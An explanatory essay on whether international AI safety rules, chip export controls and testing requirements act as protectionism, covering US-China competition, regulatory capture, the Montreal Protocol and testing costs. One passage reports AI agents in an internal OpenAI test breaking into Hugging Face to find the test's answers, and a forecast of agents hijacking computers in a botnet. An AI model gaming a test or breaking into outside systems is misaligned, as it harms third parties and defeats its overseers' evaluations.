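# Protectionism objections to international AI safety standards, export controls and testing rules

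## What the objection says and which rules it targets

The protectionism objection to AI safety rules is the argument that a rule offered as a safeguard against dangerous AI in fact shelters certain companies or countries from competition. Critics raise it against limits on AI development, compulsory testing, export controls on computer chips and AI models, and restrictions on foreign AI products. The argument is old in trade policy, where governments have often defended import barriers on grounds of health or security. It became prominent in AI in 2026, when the heads of leading US AI companies asked for regulation of their industry and the US government tightened its limits on Chinese developers' access to American chips.

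Protectionism here means government measures that favour home producers over foreign competitors, openly or under another stated purpose. Tariffs and import quotas are the familiar instruments, but subsidies and requirements about how a product performs can have the same effect, even if the government doesn't intend it. Aaronson (2025) points out in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* that some domestic policies favour home producers by accident, and that trade agreements therefore contain exceptions for aims such as public health, privacy and national security.

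An incumbent is a developer established at or near the front of the market, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Shielding incumbents differs somewhat from protectionism, because a rule too expensive for newcomers hurts a start-up in California as much as one in Paris. People conflate the two in AI because so many incumbents are American.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers use proxies. The EU's AI Act places stricter obligations on models whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation*, cites a count of 12 developers that have probably passed this threshold, seven of them American and one European. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, uses financial thresholds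 instead. According to amuse, in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, the bill's heaviest duties would fall on developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years. A rich newcomer with no sales would exceed the EU threshold but not the American ones, so the choice of proxy determines which developers face the strictest rules.

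An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, are public. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* explains that customers can install such a model on their own machines, adapt it and pay less for it. Many of these models come from China. Developers cannot recall open-weight models after release, so safety rules tend to restrict them heavily. Because these models also undercut the incumbents' subscriptions, critics tend to distrust those rules.

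An export control is a legal limit on supplying goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons. In AI it applies mostly to advanced chips, though the US government has also restricted foreign access to a model, Anthropic's Mythos, as The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* notes. Export controls don't fit the usual meaning of protectionism well. A tariff helps domestic producers by keeping out competing foreign goods, but a chip control reduces American chipmakers' sales by limiting their exports. Any protection goes instead to American AI developers, whose foreign rivals have to train with less computing power.

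### Motive, effect and design

People who call a safety rule protectionist may be making a claim about motive (its proponents want protection), effect (it gives protection, whatever anyone intends) or design (it is stricter or more selective than its safety purpose requires). Much of the dispute consists of answering one of these claims with another. For example, a licensing scheme may harm start-ups even if the chief executive who supports it is sincere about the dangers of AI. A rule can also cost foreign firms money without being a pretext, as a ban on leaded petrol costs every firm that sells it, foreign or domestic.

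Evidence on motive comes from lobbying records, internal documents, the timing of a demand, and whether its proponents also back rules that would burden them. Townhall's opinion column *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) applies the last test to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei asks for outside audits, a fixed cost that a large company absorbs easily, and leaves out product liability, which would grow with what Anthropic's products do. The omission is thin evidence of a protectionist motive, because someone worried about catastrophe might also prefer audits before the event to lawsuits after it. The timing suggests a different motive. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, itself a hostile piece, dates his calls for a testing regime to 2023, well before cheap Chinese models threatened anybody's revenue. Max von Thun, who directs the European arm of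 the Open Markets Institute, told Tom's Hardware that many of these views about safety are "very genuinely held" and that the companies are nonetheless commercially vulnerable. The same person can have both sincere safety concerns and a commercial interest, and then motive settles very little. Goble (2026), in *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety*, sensibly concludes that critics should instead ask who could afford to comply.

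Showing that a rule has a protectionist effect is difficult because it requires comparing market entry, prices or release dates with what would have happened without the rule. For example, a US restriction on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centres abroad took effect on 19 November 2026. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) relays a Reuters report of 26 November that Zhipu, a Chinese developer, was behind schedule with a model due that month. One source thought the restriction could push the release into 2027, but it can explain little of the delay up to the time of the report because it had been in force for only a week. US companies were also trying to stop Chinese developers from using distillation, which is the training of one model on the outputs of another. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that this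 would probably affect Chinese developers sooner than the limits on computing, which matter more for the next generation of models. A slower Chinese release schedule in 2027 would be evidence of an effect, but the effect of the chip restriction would still have to be separated from that of the efforts to stop distillation.

Claims about design are the easiest to check, because most of the evidence is in the text of the rule. The stated purpose of the same November restriction, for example, is to stop companies from getting round existing chip controls by using data centres in third countries, according to BIS (2026), the export-control bureau of the US Commerce Department. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that exporters need a licence to supply any data centre that will give companies with headquarters in China, and in certain other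 states, more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. This requirement fits the stated purpose, as does an exemption for the recommendation software of online shops and social networks, which a measure aimed at Chinese business in general would be unlikely to contain.

Another provision fits the objection less obviously. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil because of the risk that someone will divert them, unless the recipient is a US-headquartered company that meets reporting requirements. The US government can answer that it has more control over an American parent company than over a Malaysian one. Whether this justifies the difference depends on how much risk would remain if a Malaysian operator filed the same reports, and an investigator could find this out without knowing what US officials intended.

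### Four types of rule

The objection targets rules that limit development, require testing, restrict exports or restrict foreign models in the domestic market. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, two members of the US Congress, would prohibit AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and would pause advanced development until a new federal agency has written its rules. The FRONTIER Act would make very large developers hire licensed outside assessors to judge whether their published safety plans keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. The November rule on chips in overseas data centres restricts exports. Rules affecting foreign models in the domestic market include China's requirement that generative AI services capable of influencing public opinion file or register with its internet regulator. MLex's *China's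 generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 748 services had completed the national filing by the end of 2025.

A measure can belong to more than one type. The Sanders and Casar bill also includes what amounts to a testing rule, since it would require federal approval before a company deploys an advanced system (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

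The type of rule matters because protection would work differently in each case. A limit on development that binds only American laboratories puts them at a disadvantage to foreign rivals, and President Trump's complaint about AI regulation is that it would help China. Such a limit starts to protect the leading laboratories only when it also binds their foreign rivals, and the Sanders and Casar bill would commit the United States to seeking that through international agreements and export controls. The bill was unlikely to pass Congress when its sponsors presented it. The FRONTIER Act is also still a bill, so claims about how either would affect competition are forecasts. The chip rule and the Chinese filing requirement are in force, so critics can at least point to companies that have had to deal with them.

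### Who accuses whom

Chinese officials accuse the United States of protectionism. In September 2026 China's commerce ministry called US complaints about distillation further proof that the United States pursues "technological hegemony" and suppresses competition, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry added that US firms distil Chinese models too. Aaronson records that US officials have replied to such charges by saying their export controls target technologies with military uses, not China's economic growth. However, the mission statement at the foot of the BIS announcement lists economic objectives along with national security, and includes a commitment to promote continued US "strategic technology leadership". This is general evidence of motive and does not show how much weight the economic aim had in any particular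 rule. Semafor's *China mulls curbing foreign access to its AI models* reported in July 2026 that Beijing had discussed curbing foreign access to its own best models, including open ones.

Within the United States, the objection is directed at American laboratories. When Amodei proposed in September 2026 that the leading companies slow down together, David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, wrote that insisting on a regulatory framework of their own would reveal "another bid for regulatory capture", as quoted by Townhall. Regulatory capture is the shaping of regulation by an industry, or part of it, to its own advantage. Sacks's complaint concerns incumbents and their challengers, whatever their nationality. Kinský applies it to competition between Europe and the United States in a Czech commentary, *AI firmy samy žádají bezpečnostní brzdu*. He argues that European start-ups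 would bear the cost of standards that American leaders had proposed, and that Europe would end up safer but more dependent on American models.

US industry objects to the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act. *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026) gives the position of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology lobby. Trade bodies from Australia, Canada and Japan joined the association in a letter objecting to rules that judge a supplier by its ownership or the location of its headquarters, according to CNA's *Australia, Canada, Japan trade bodies fret over being left out*. The European Commission openly presents the proposal as a way to build up home industries and reduce dependence on US companies.

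The AI Act is a harder case. Nagrath, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, objects that the ceiling on its fines rises with a company's worldwide turnover, which exposes large American firms most. But Nagrath also reports that US chatbots take more than 95 per cent of European chatbot traffic. In that market, even an even-handed rule would fall mainly on American firms.

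Americans also describe China as the closed market. According to The Hawk's *US report casts China as systemic rival, not just trade challenge* (2026), the US Trade Representative's annual report on trade barriers finds that Beijing still plans to replace foreign technology with domestic alternatives. One instrument is a 2022 directive known as Document 79. It gives state-owned firms in sectors such as finance and energy until 2027 to swap the foreign software they use for other products, and they must report on their progress every quarter. Aaronson treats it as retaliation for US controls. Both sides have restricted access to chatbots. Feng's *China names and shames agents offering unauthorised access to ChatGPT* describes how Chinese regulators punished several website operators in the first half of 2024 over unauthorised access to ChatGPT, while OpenAI was itself blocking users in China.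 The absence of American chatbots from China is therefore poor evidence of how much Chinese rules alone keep out.

### Aaronson's study of AI nationalism

Most of these accusers have a stake in the rule they attack. Aaronson, a trade scholar at George Washington University, examines several governments at once. Other scholars use "AI sovereignty" to mean a country's capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI. Aaronson prefers "AI nationalism" for the policies that governments pursue in the name of sovereignty, because those policies are oriented towards the nation, and says their supporters treat AI as a contest that only one player can win. The term covers public money for home developers, restrictions on data, local-content requirements and export controls. Where a policy benefits one country at the expense of others, Aaronson calls it "beggar thy neighbour", an older term from the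 economist Joan Robinson. The United States is the extreme case in the study because it has gone further than any other government in denying a rival chips, data and capital together.

The main finding is that AI nationalist policies appear to help the countries that already have the largest and most established technology firms at several levels of the AI supply chain. One reason is that even Germany cannot keep up with American, Saudi and Chinese investment. Another is the cost of compliance. Rules requiring local data storage make cloud services more expensive to provide, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft can spread that expense more easily than a small local provider.

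The word "appear" is warranted because Aaronson follows policies through a set of cases that Aaronson calls selective and incomplete, and does not estimate how any country would have fared without them. The research cited in the article on innovation is mixed, and includes a World Bank study in which US export controls reduced innovation in both the United States and China. This does not refute the main finding, because a country can do worse in absolute terms and still gain on its rivals, but "help" may mean only a better relative position.

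Most of the policies in the study also have no safety purpose. One that comes close to a safety rule is the EU requirement that developers of high-risk AI systems disclose how they obtained, labelled and processed their training data. Aaronson judges that the EU did not intend to discriminate between domestic and foreign producers, but that the requirement could still look discriminatory because most of the high-risk models are American or Chinese.

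## Universal and instrumental reasons for international rules

Aaronson finds that AI nationalism appears to help the countries already ahead, but this does not settle whether other countries could have reason to accept a rule that burdens them. Countries do accept such rules. For example, a fishing quota places the greatest burden on the country with the largest fleet, but that country may still want the quota because the fish would run out without it.

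A universal justification for a rule is a reason that every affected country could accept, regardless of which one leads in AI. An instrumental justification is that the rule serves a further goal of its proponents, such as keeping a national lead. "Testing models for help with biological weapons protects people everywhere" is a universal justification, and "testing will make foreign customers trust American models" is an instrumental one. A rule can have both. The protectionism objection is most serious where the only justification is instrumental, because a country that doesn't share the goal has no reason to comply except fear of the consequences of refusing.

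### The universal case

The argument for limits that everyone could accept runs roughly as follows:

1. Frontier models can cause serious harm outside the country of their developer.
2. The people exposed to this harm cannot protect themselves adequately by measures of their own.
3. Limits on developers would reduce the harm, but only if they covered every developer able to cause it and outsiders could check compliance.
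4. For each country, the protection is worth more than the limits cost.
5. Therefore every country has reason to accept limits on every such developer, its own included.

A critic can deny any of the first four. There is now some evidence that harm can reach outsiders. In July 2026, during an internal test at OpenAI, a group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where they expected to find some of the test's answers, as The American Conservative recounts. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) concedes that the incident hurt nobody and did minimal damage, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A botnet can include computers in any country. Although the break-in did happen,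 the universal case needs something like the botnet forecast to be true, and that forecast comes from an interested party.

McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, reject the premise. They cite research that AI is unlikely to create new chemical, biological or nuclear threats, and they expect it to strengthen cyber defences. The claim about cyber defences has held up poorly. A criticism from the Internet Governance Project, a research group, has held up better. In February 2025 it complained of a "missing threat model" in American security policy, because officials call Chinese technology dangerous without showing which vulnerability someone will exploit, at what scale, for how long and to what effect. The complaint concerned apps and network equipment, but it is fair to ask for a threat model from anyone who wants limits on AI models or export controls.

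Whether other countries can protect themselves depends on the harm. They can at least repair their software against cyberattacks. Amodei writes in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that severe biological risks may be much harder to manage because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders. Market pressure doesn't help much in either case. The policy writer Aditya Sinha points out in *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, published in The New Indian Express, that OpenAI's agents attacked third parties rather than OpenAI's customers, so customers' choice of supplier doesn't account for the damage. Sinha considers legal liability the right instrument, but it works only after the harm has occurred. It would also work poorly across borders, since a hospital in Kenya would have to win a case against a laboratory in California or Hangzhou and then collect the money.

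The doubts about checking compliance are stronger. McBride and Thierer argue that inspectors would need deep access to models, data and code, and that companies and governments would refuse it. Sinha points out that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because nobody could detect them from a distance. A data centre where an AI system is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. This is a bigger problem for some limits than for others, since outsiders have a better chance of tracking chip deliveries than of measuring how fast a laboratory improves its models.

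The premise about what each country gives up gets less attention, although it matters more. A country with no frontier developer gives up little today by accepting limits on development, while a country just behind the leader gives up its chance to overtake. Whether protection makes up for that depends on how bad its government thinks a loss of control over AI would be and how much it expects the winner to gain. Sinha describes a model of a two-player race, by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, with four parameters: these two, the gap in capability, and the uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. The more the winner stands to gain, the fewer the conditions under which both players would rationally stop. When President Trump says that whoever wins AI wins, he is describing the case in which agreement is least likely.

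If all four premises hold, every country has reason to accept some limits, but the premises don't determine which ones. A freeze at today's capabilities, a ceiling well above today's best model and a uniform testing requirement might each be better for every country than no rule, but they would distribute the burdens very differently. A freeze, for instance, would keep today's leaders ahead. A government can therefore accept the whole universal case and call a particular rule protectionist without contradicting itself.

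In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane propose a standard for when an international institution has the right to make rules. Their standard is more usable than requiring rules that every country prefers to every alternative, which would be too demanding. They set it below full justice because countries disagree about justice and need institutions in the meantime. Democratic states must continue to consent to the institution. It must not persist in serious injustices, above all violations of basic human rights. It must provide benefits that countries could not otherwise obtain, and its legitimacy comes into doubt if a feasible alternative would do significantly better. Its conduct must match its stated goals and procedures. So that others can judge whether it meets these conditions, it must also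 release reliable information and leave its goals open to challenge from outside.

On this account, an AI safety body that approved American models faster than equally risky Chinese ones would fail because its conduct didn't match its stated purpose, and nobody would need to prove a motive. The account is also less demanding than a universal justification in that it requires only democracies to consent. Buchanan and Keohane reason that a government that doesn't answer to its people cannot reliably consent for them. China's refusal would therefore not by itself make an AI institution illegitimate, although it might make the institution useless.

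### A lead as room to slow down

Amodei gave a much better instrumental argument than the crude one that our country ought to win. He made it in an interview with ChinaTalk in early 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model close to the American frontier. If two rival states are level, he argued, each has strong economic and military reasons to press on, and neither can take the time to be careful. A law can slow every company within one country at once, but no authority can do the same for both the United States and China. A country with a two-year lead, however, could spend six months of it making its models safe and still be ahead. Accelerating to build that lead uses up the time for care, while holding the rival back does not. Export controls on chips hold the rival back, so they contribute to safety. Amodei added that the plan might prove futile.

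Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* had already argued that every month of lead would matter for safety, because a tight race forces both sides to abandon caution. The choice of chips as the instrument reflects a judgement about what a government can control. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap.

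Amodei's argument also has a moral part, without which it would apply just as well to a Chinese lead. He expects authoritarian governments to use powerful AI for repression and military domination. Anthropic argued in a May 2026 paper that democracies must lead so that they can shape the rules and norms for the technology. According to ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the paper describes one scenario for 2028 in which America has a commanding lead and another in which China is about level with it, which ends in authoritarian leadership. Parity therefore counts as a defeat, which leaves little room for an agreement between equals.

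By September 2026 Amodei wanted a slowdown. Shultz (2026), in the hostile piece *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes his condition that any slowdown by American companies be "limited by the lead" they hold over authoritarian regimes. Amodei argued that a longer slowdown would let Chinese projects pull ahead while running the risks that American companies were trying to avoid. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still argues that the United States should seek coordination with China on AI safety while maintaining export controls.

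In November 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that America had about ten times as much computing power as China, giving it a lead of one to two years. The more recent estimates in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026) are mostly lower. Publicly released Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, according to the research group Epoch AI, and the article adds two months because American companies keep their best models in-house for longer. The think tank IFP calculates that a sixteenfold American advantage in computing should give a lead of about 13 months, and that Chinese developers close about half of that gap through distillation.

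Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two", which is longer than the American lead of seven to nine months. American developers would lose that lead if they slowed down by that much and Chinese developers kept their pace, but the ChinaTalk article gives reasons to think that Chinese developers would slow down too. They learn from American models, buy training data months later at a fraction of the price and adopt techniques that others have already proved, so they would have fewer advances to follow. If they slowed by half as much as the Americans, a one-year delay in the United States would shorten the lead by six months. Longer testing of finished models before release might not shorten it, since Chinese developers would also have to wait for the new models. The article concludes that the United States could probably regulate on its own without falling behind.

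Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks this is far too optimistic about how much time safety needs. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland argues that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, which no existing lead could cover, so international coordination is probably necessary. If Lifland is right, the instrumental argument partly undermines itself, because years of slowdown require China's cooperation, which tighter controls make harder to get. If a few months are enough, the present lead already covers them and the case for tightening is weaker. The argument is strongest if the necessary delay is a little longer than the lead and better controls could make up the difference, but nobody knows whether the delay falls in that range.

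### What the country behind is offered

A joint slowdown needs the other country's agreement, unlike an export control, which binds only the seller. Under the instrumental argument, the country that is behind has no reason to comply. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, who objects that Amodei admits he will eventually need China's cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead. His comments come from a report in the state-backed Global Times, but the point is hard to answer even if one discounts the source.

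Some American writers who want a deal agree with this objection. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. It proposes that the United States threaten "throttling", and be prepared to carry it out, to encourage a mutual deal. The threat would give China a reason to comply only while it lasts, and would still leave China with a strong incentive to cheat where inspectors cannot look.

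Sinha draws a different lesson from the Leuven model. In one of its four outcomes, the leader pauses while the country behind sprints to catch up, which is the danger Amodei describes. In the model, this situation ends when the country behind becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when the supply of chips shrinks. Sinha counts three paragraphs on chips in Amodei's September essay and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

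Amodei said something close to this in 2025, when he told ChinaTalk that cooperation would require really strong evidence of a threat to the United States, China and every other country. He urged people who wanted a pause to work first on producing that evidence. He was asking for a universal justification, and there are faint signs that China might listen to one. NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* reports that a Global Times editorial rejected his plan as an attempt at "regulatory monopolies" but also warned that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI. The warning is self-serving, but it presupposes that the risk is real.

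Pressure could also make a common rule harder to enforce. Cai, a scholar interviewed in a piece published by Fudan University, expects that more American pressure on Chinese models would reorganise the contest around a global open-source ecosystem. If that happened, more of the world's capable models would be impossible for any government to recall.

Amodei does offer something to the countries that are behind. In June he proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment among its members, deny them to adversaries and coordinate rules on testing. Less aligned countries could join once they met its standards, and ideally the whole world would. The offer might be worth a lot to Vietnam or Saudi Arabia. But one of the standards is rejecting AI-powered repression, so the Chinese government would probably have to change how it rules the country to qualify.

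### Four tests

Proponents usually give universal and instrumental reasons together, so it helps to ask whether they would still support the rule if they were in a different position.

One test of an international rule is whether its proponents would accept it if they were behind. If Chinese developers were nine months ahead, and Beijing proposed that everybody slow down by no more than China's lead while it denied the United States advanced chips, no American government would sign. Amodei could answer that he objects to authoritarian rule, not to second place, so a fairer test puts another democracy in front. It is far from obvious that Anthropic would welcome a rule under which India kept a nine-month lead and decided who could buy chips. Sinha, who places India third, observes that every tool for slowing China also slows everyone else. The mandatory testing that Amodei proposed in June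 does much better on this test. Outside assessors would examine models above a certain computing threshold for risks in cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. A developer in second place has at least as much reason as the leader to want its competitor's models examined for these risks.

A rule should also bind its proponent's own firms. Anthropic's record on this is mixed, though better than its harshest critics allow. Before any law required it, the company committed to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees, and Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that it has delayed some of its own training. Chip controls, however, forbid sales by Nvidia, whereas Anthropic buys advanced chips and doesn't export them.

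Another question is whether the proponent would keep the rule after losing the advantage. A slowdown limited by the lead fails this test, because when the lead is zero, so is the permitted slowdown. American restraint would end just when the two countries were level, which by Amodei's reasoning in 2025 is when racing is most dangerous. He also told ChinaTalk that policy should aim at a critical period ending in 2030 at the latest, and that China would probably catch up in chipmaking over 10 to 15 years. On that view, export controls are a temporary measure. Such a measure can be justified, but a government that defends it as a permanent principle of safety is giving the wrong reason for it. Testing whether models help with biological weapons would still be justified without a lead, because a pathogen designed with the second-best model is no less deadly.

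Finally, rules should place burdens where the risk is. Amodei's remark that there is no reason to ban sales of games consoles to China is consistent with this, as is a testing rule that applies above a computing threshold whatever the developer's nationality. Anthropic's own sales policy fits less well. According to Chhabra, since September 2025 the company has refused to provide its models to firms anywhere with majority owners in China or other restricted regions. A Chinese-owned shipping company in Rotterdam loses access even if it has never done anything dangerous. Anthropic might reply that ownership is the best available sign of who could pass a model's outputs to a Chinese laboratory. This is a checkable claim about risk, and it could be true.

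### Bootleggers and Baptists

None of these tests depends on whether the proponent stands to gain. The American Conservative says that Anthropic would benefit massively from Amodei's proposals. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, also quoted by Stan, notes that the company competes with Chinese open models. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that it is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. These are good reasons for suspicion, but they don't show that a rule is bad. A manufacturer of fire doors profits from a law that requires them, but the merits of the law depend on how many people it saves, what it costs and what else would work.

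A proponent's self-interest does become evidence when the public has to take their word for something. Amodei reports that AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer of 2026 because it now helps to build its own successors. Anthropic and its competitors hold much of the data that would confirm this, so outsiders should discount his testimony somewhat until independent evaluators can confirm it. His admission that Anthropic's systems had caused incidents similar to the Hugging Face break-in, though less severe, deserves more trust because it doesn't help the company commercially. Self-interest is also evidence when several rules would protect the public about equally well and an interested party picks the one that hurts its rivals most.

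Bruce Yandle, an American economist, described the political side of this in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). His example is the laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported them on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, gained one day a week without legal competition. The Baptists supplied a reason that politicians could repeat in public, and the bootleggers had money at stake and could spend some of it on political support. Yandle's theory is that social regulation lasts when both kinds of group want it. They need not conspire, or even meet, and the Baptists can be wholly sincere. (George Stigler, another economist, had gone further and held that industries as a rule acquire regulation for their own benefit.)

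The bootleggers' influence tends to show in the form a rule takes. A law against drinking on Sundays would have served the Baptists' purpose better, but the bootleggers would have lost their best day for sales. In *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler found a similar pattern in American air-pollution law. After 1977, new coal-fired power stations in effect had to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Some environmental groups supported the requirement. So did eastern producers of high-sulphur coal, because it removed the main reason to buy cleaner coal from the West.

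In AI, the AI Futures Project is about as close to a pure Baptist as one can find, since it sells no frontier models. Lifland wants AI research and development paused as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and wants a slowdown that preserves the American lead. On Yandle's theory, if legislators adopt the restrictions on chips and foreign rivals but drop whatever would take away the leading companies' position, the bootleggers will have shaped the rule. One weakness of the theory is that some company gains from almost any regulation, so a determined critic can find a bootlegger behind every one afterward.

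### The Montreal Protocol

A mixture of public danger and private gain once produced a rule that every country accepted. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and aerosol sprays, and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, where it shields people from ultraviolet radiation. No country could protect the ozone above its own territory by acting alone, and any country's emissions did damage everywhere, so the first two premises of the universal case held almost perfectly.

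DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, opposed controls for years before supporting international limits in 1986. The United States had banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978, while European producers still sold them for that use. A treaty would also create demand for substitutes that DuPont was well placed to develop and could sell at higher prices. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that these commercial prospects shaped the company's change of position. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalls in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that European industrialists believed at the time that American firms had secretly developed substitutes and wanted to capture European export markets.

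This was a protectionism objection, and the Europeans had a point about DuPont's interests, but those interests settled nothing about the ozone layer. The United States had reason to want the rule even without any commercial advantage. The economist Scott Barrett reports in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) official American estimates that cutting CFCs, even if no other country did, would have brought the United States long-run benefits of more than $1.3 trillion, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths, at a cost of about $21 billion.

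The treaty put heavy pressure on countries that stayed out. From 1990 its members could not import CFCs from non-members, and later bans covered exports and goods such as refrigerators. Without these bans, production could have moved to countries with no limits. Members could easily have used the bans to protect their own chemical industries, but the treaty exempted any non-member that they found to be in full compliance with the same limits. A country could therefore avoid the bans by limiting CFCs, even if it didn't sign.

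Poorer countries still had a grievance, because they had caused little of the damage and stood to buy expensive substitutes from the companies that had caused most of it. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries with low consumption ten extra years to meet each limit. India and China held out for more, and in 1990 the members agreed on a fund to pay the additional costs of switching, with developed and developing countries holding equal numbers of seats on its executive committee. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992, and eventually every member of the United Nations did. The Protocol ultimately required all of them to give up CFCs, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons that the other members must forgo.

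AI differs from CFCs in some important ways. A refrigerator works about as well with a substitute for CFCs, but a government that gives up a more capable model may have no substitute. CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, while frontier models are nearly all of Anthropic's. Scientists could also measure the damage to the ozone layer, but much of the fear about AI still concerns events that have not happened.

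The Montreal Protocol's treatment of outsiders applies better to AI. Amodei's coalition, like the Protocol, would use trade to penalize countries that stay out. An exception like the Protocol's would let a Chinese developer buy advanced chips once inspectors confirmed that it met the coalition's limits on dangerous models, regardless of Beijing's politics. Amodei's November plan has no such exception, because it keeps the export controls in place while the two governments discuss safety.

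## How testing and licensing costs affect competition

A testing rule can favour large developers even if every country has reason to accept it. Testing a model costs roughly the same whoever made it, so the cost takes up a much larger share of a small developer's sales. Whether this protects the largest firms depends mostly on how much testing costs, who pays, and how long approval takes.

### Raising rivals' costs

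Raising rivals' costs means gaining market advantage through measures that burden competitors more than oneself. The economists Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, contrasted it with predatory pricing, in which a dominant firm sells cheaply to drive competitors out and loses money it may never earn back. A firm that raises its competitors' costs can gain immediately, even if they stay in the market, because they produce less and it can then raise its price or take their customers. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude competitors while costing the dominant firm almost nothing. In another, from an American antitrust case, an industry-wide wage agreement in mining raised small firms' costs more than large firms' because the small firms relied more on labour.

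The dominant firm doesn't always gain. In Salop and Scheffman's model it sets the price and many small firms follow. When the small firms' costs rise they cut output, so the dominant firm can charge more for the same volume. It profits if this price rise is larger than the increase in its own average cost, which is the case when

ΔAC / ΔMC < 1 / (1 + ε / ((1 − s) × εₛ))

Here ΔAC is the increase in the dominant firm's average cost, and ΔMC is the increase in the small firms' marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. The dominant firm's market share is s, while ε and εₛ measure how strongly customers' demand and the small firms' supply respond to price. With a share of 60 per cent, ε of 1 and εₛ of 2.5, the right-hand side is one half, so the dominant firm gains if its average cost rises less than half as much as the small firms' marginal cost. If customers would readily do without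 the product, ε is large and the right-hand side is close to zero, so the dominant firm gains only if the rule costs it almost nothing.

A developer pays for testing once per model, regardless of how much the model is used. The traditional theory of raising rivals' costs doesn't fit this case well because it dealt with variable costs, which rise with output, as Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals fixed costs*. A fixed cost gives small firms no reason to cut output while they stay in business. It helps the leading firm only if it is large enough to make a competitor leave the market or decide not to enter.

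### A bill of $5 million

Suppose a law requires every developer to spend $5 million a year on testing. That is 0.05 per cent of revenue for a firm with $10 billion in revenue, but 10 per cent for a firm with $50 million, which could easily be the smaller firm's whole profit.

Real developers differ almost as much. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, according to Denain and Wu (2026) in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. The Chinese developers Z.ai (Zhipu) and MiniMax spent $216 million and $141 million over comparable 12-month periods. The same $5 million would have added 0.1 per cent to OpenAI's spending, 2.3 per cent to Z.ai's and 3.5 per cent to MiniMax's. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.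 A fixed bill would therefore be, on average, about 30 times as large a share of revenue for one of the six Chinese firms as for OpenAI or Anthropic.

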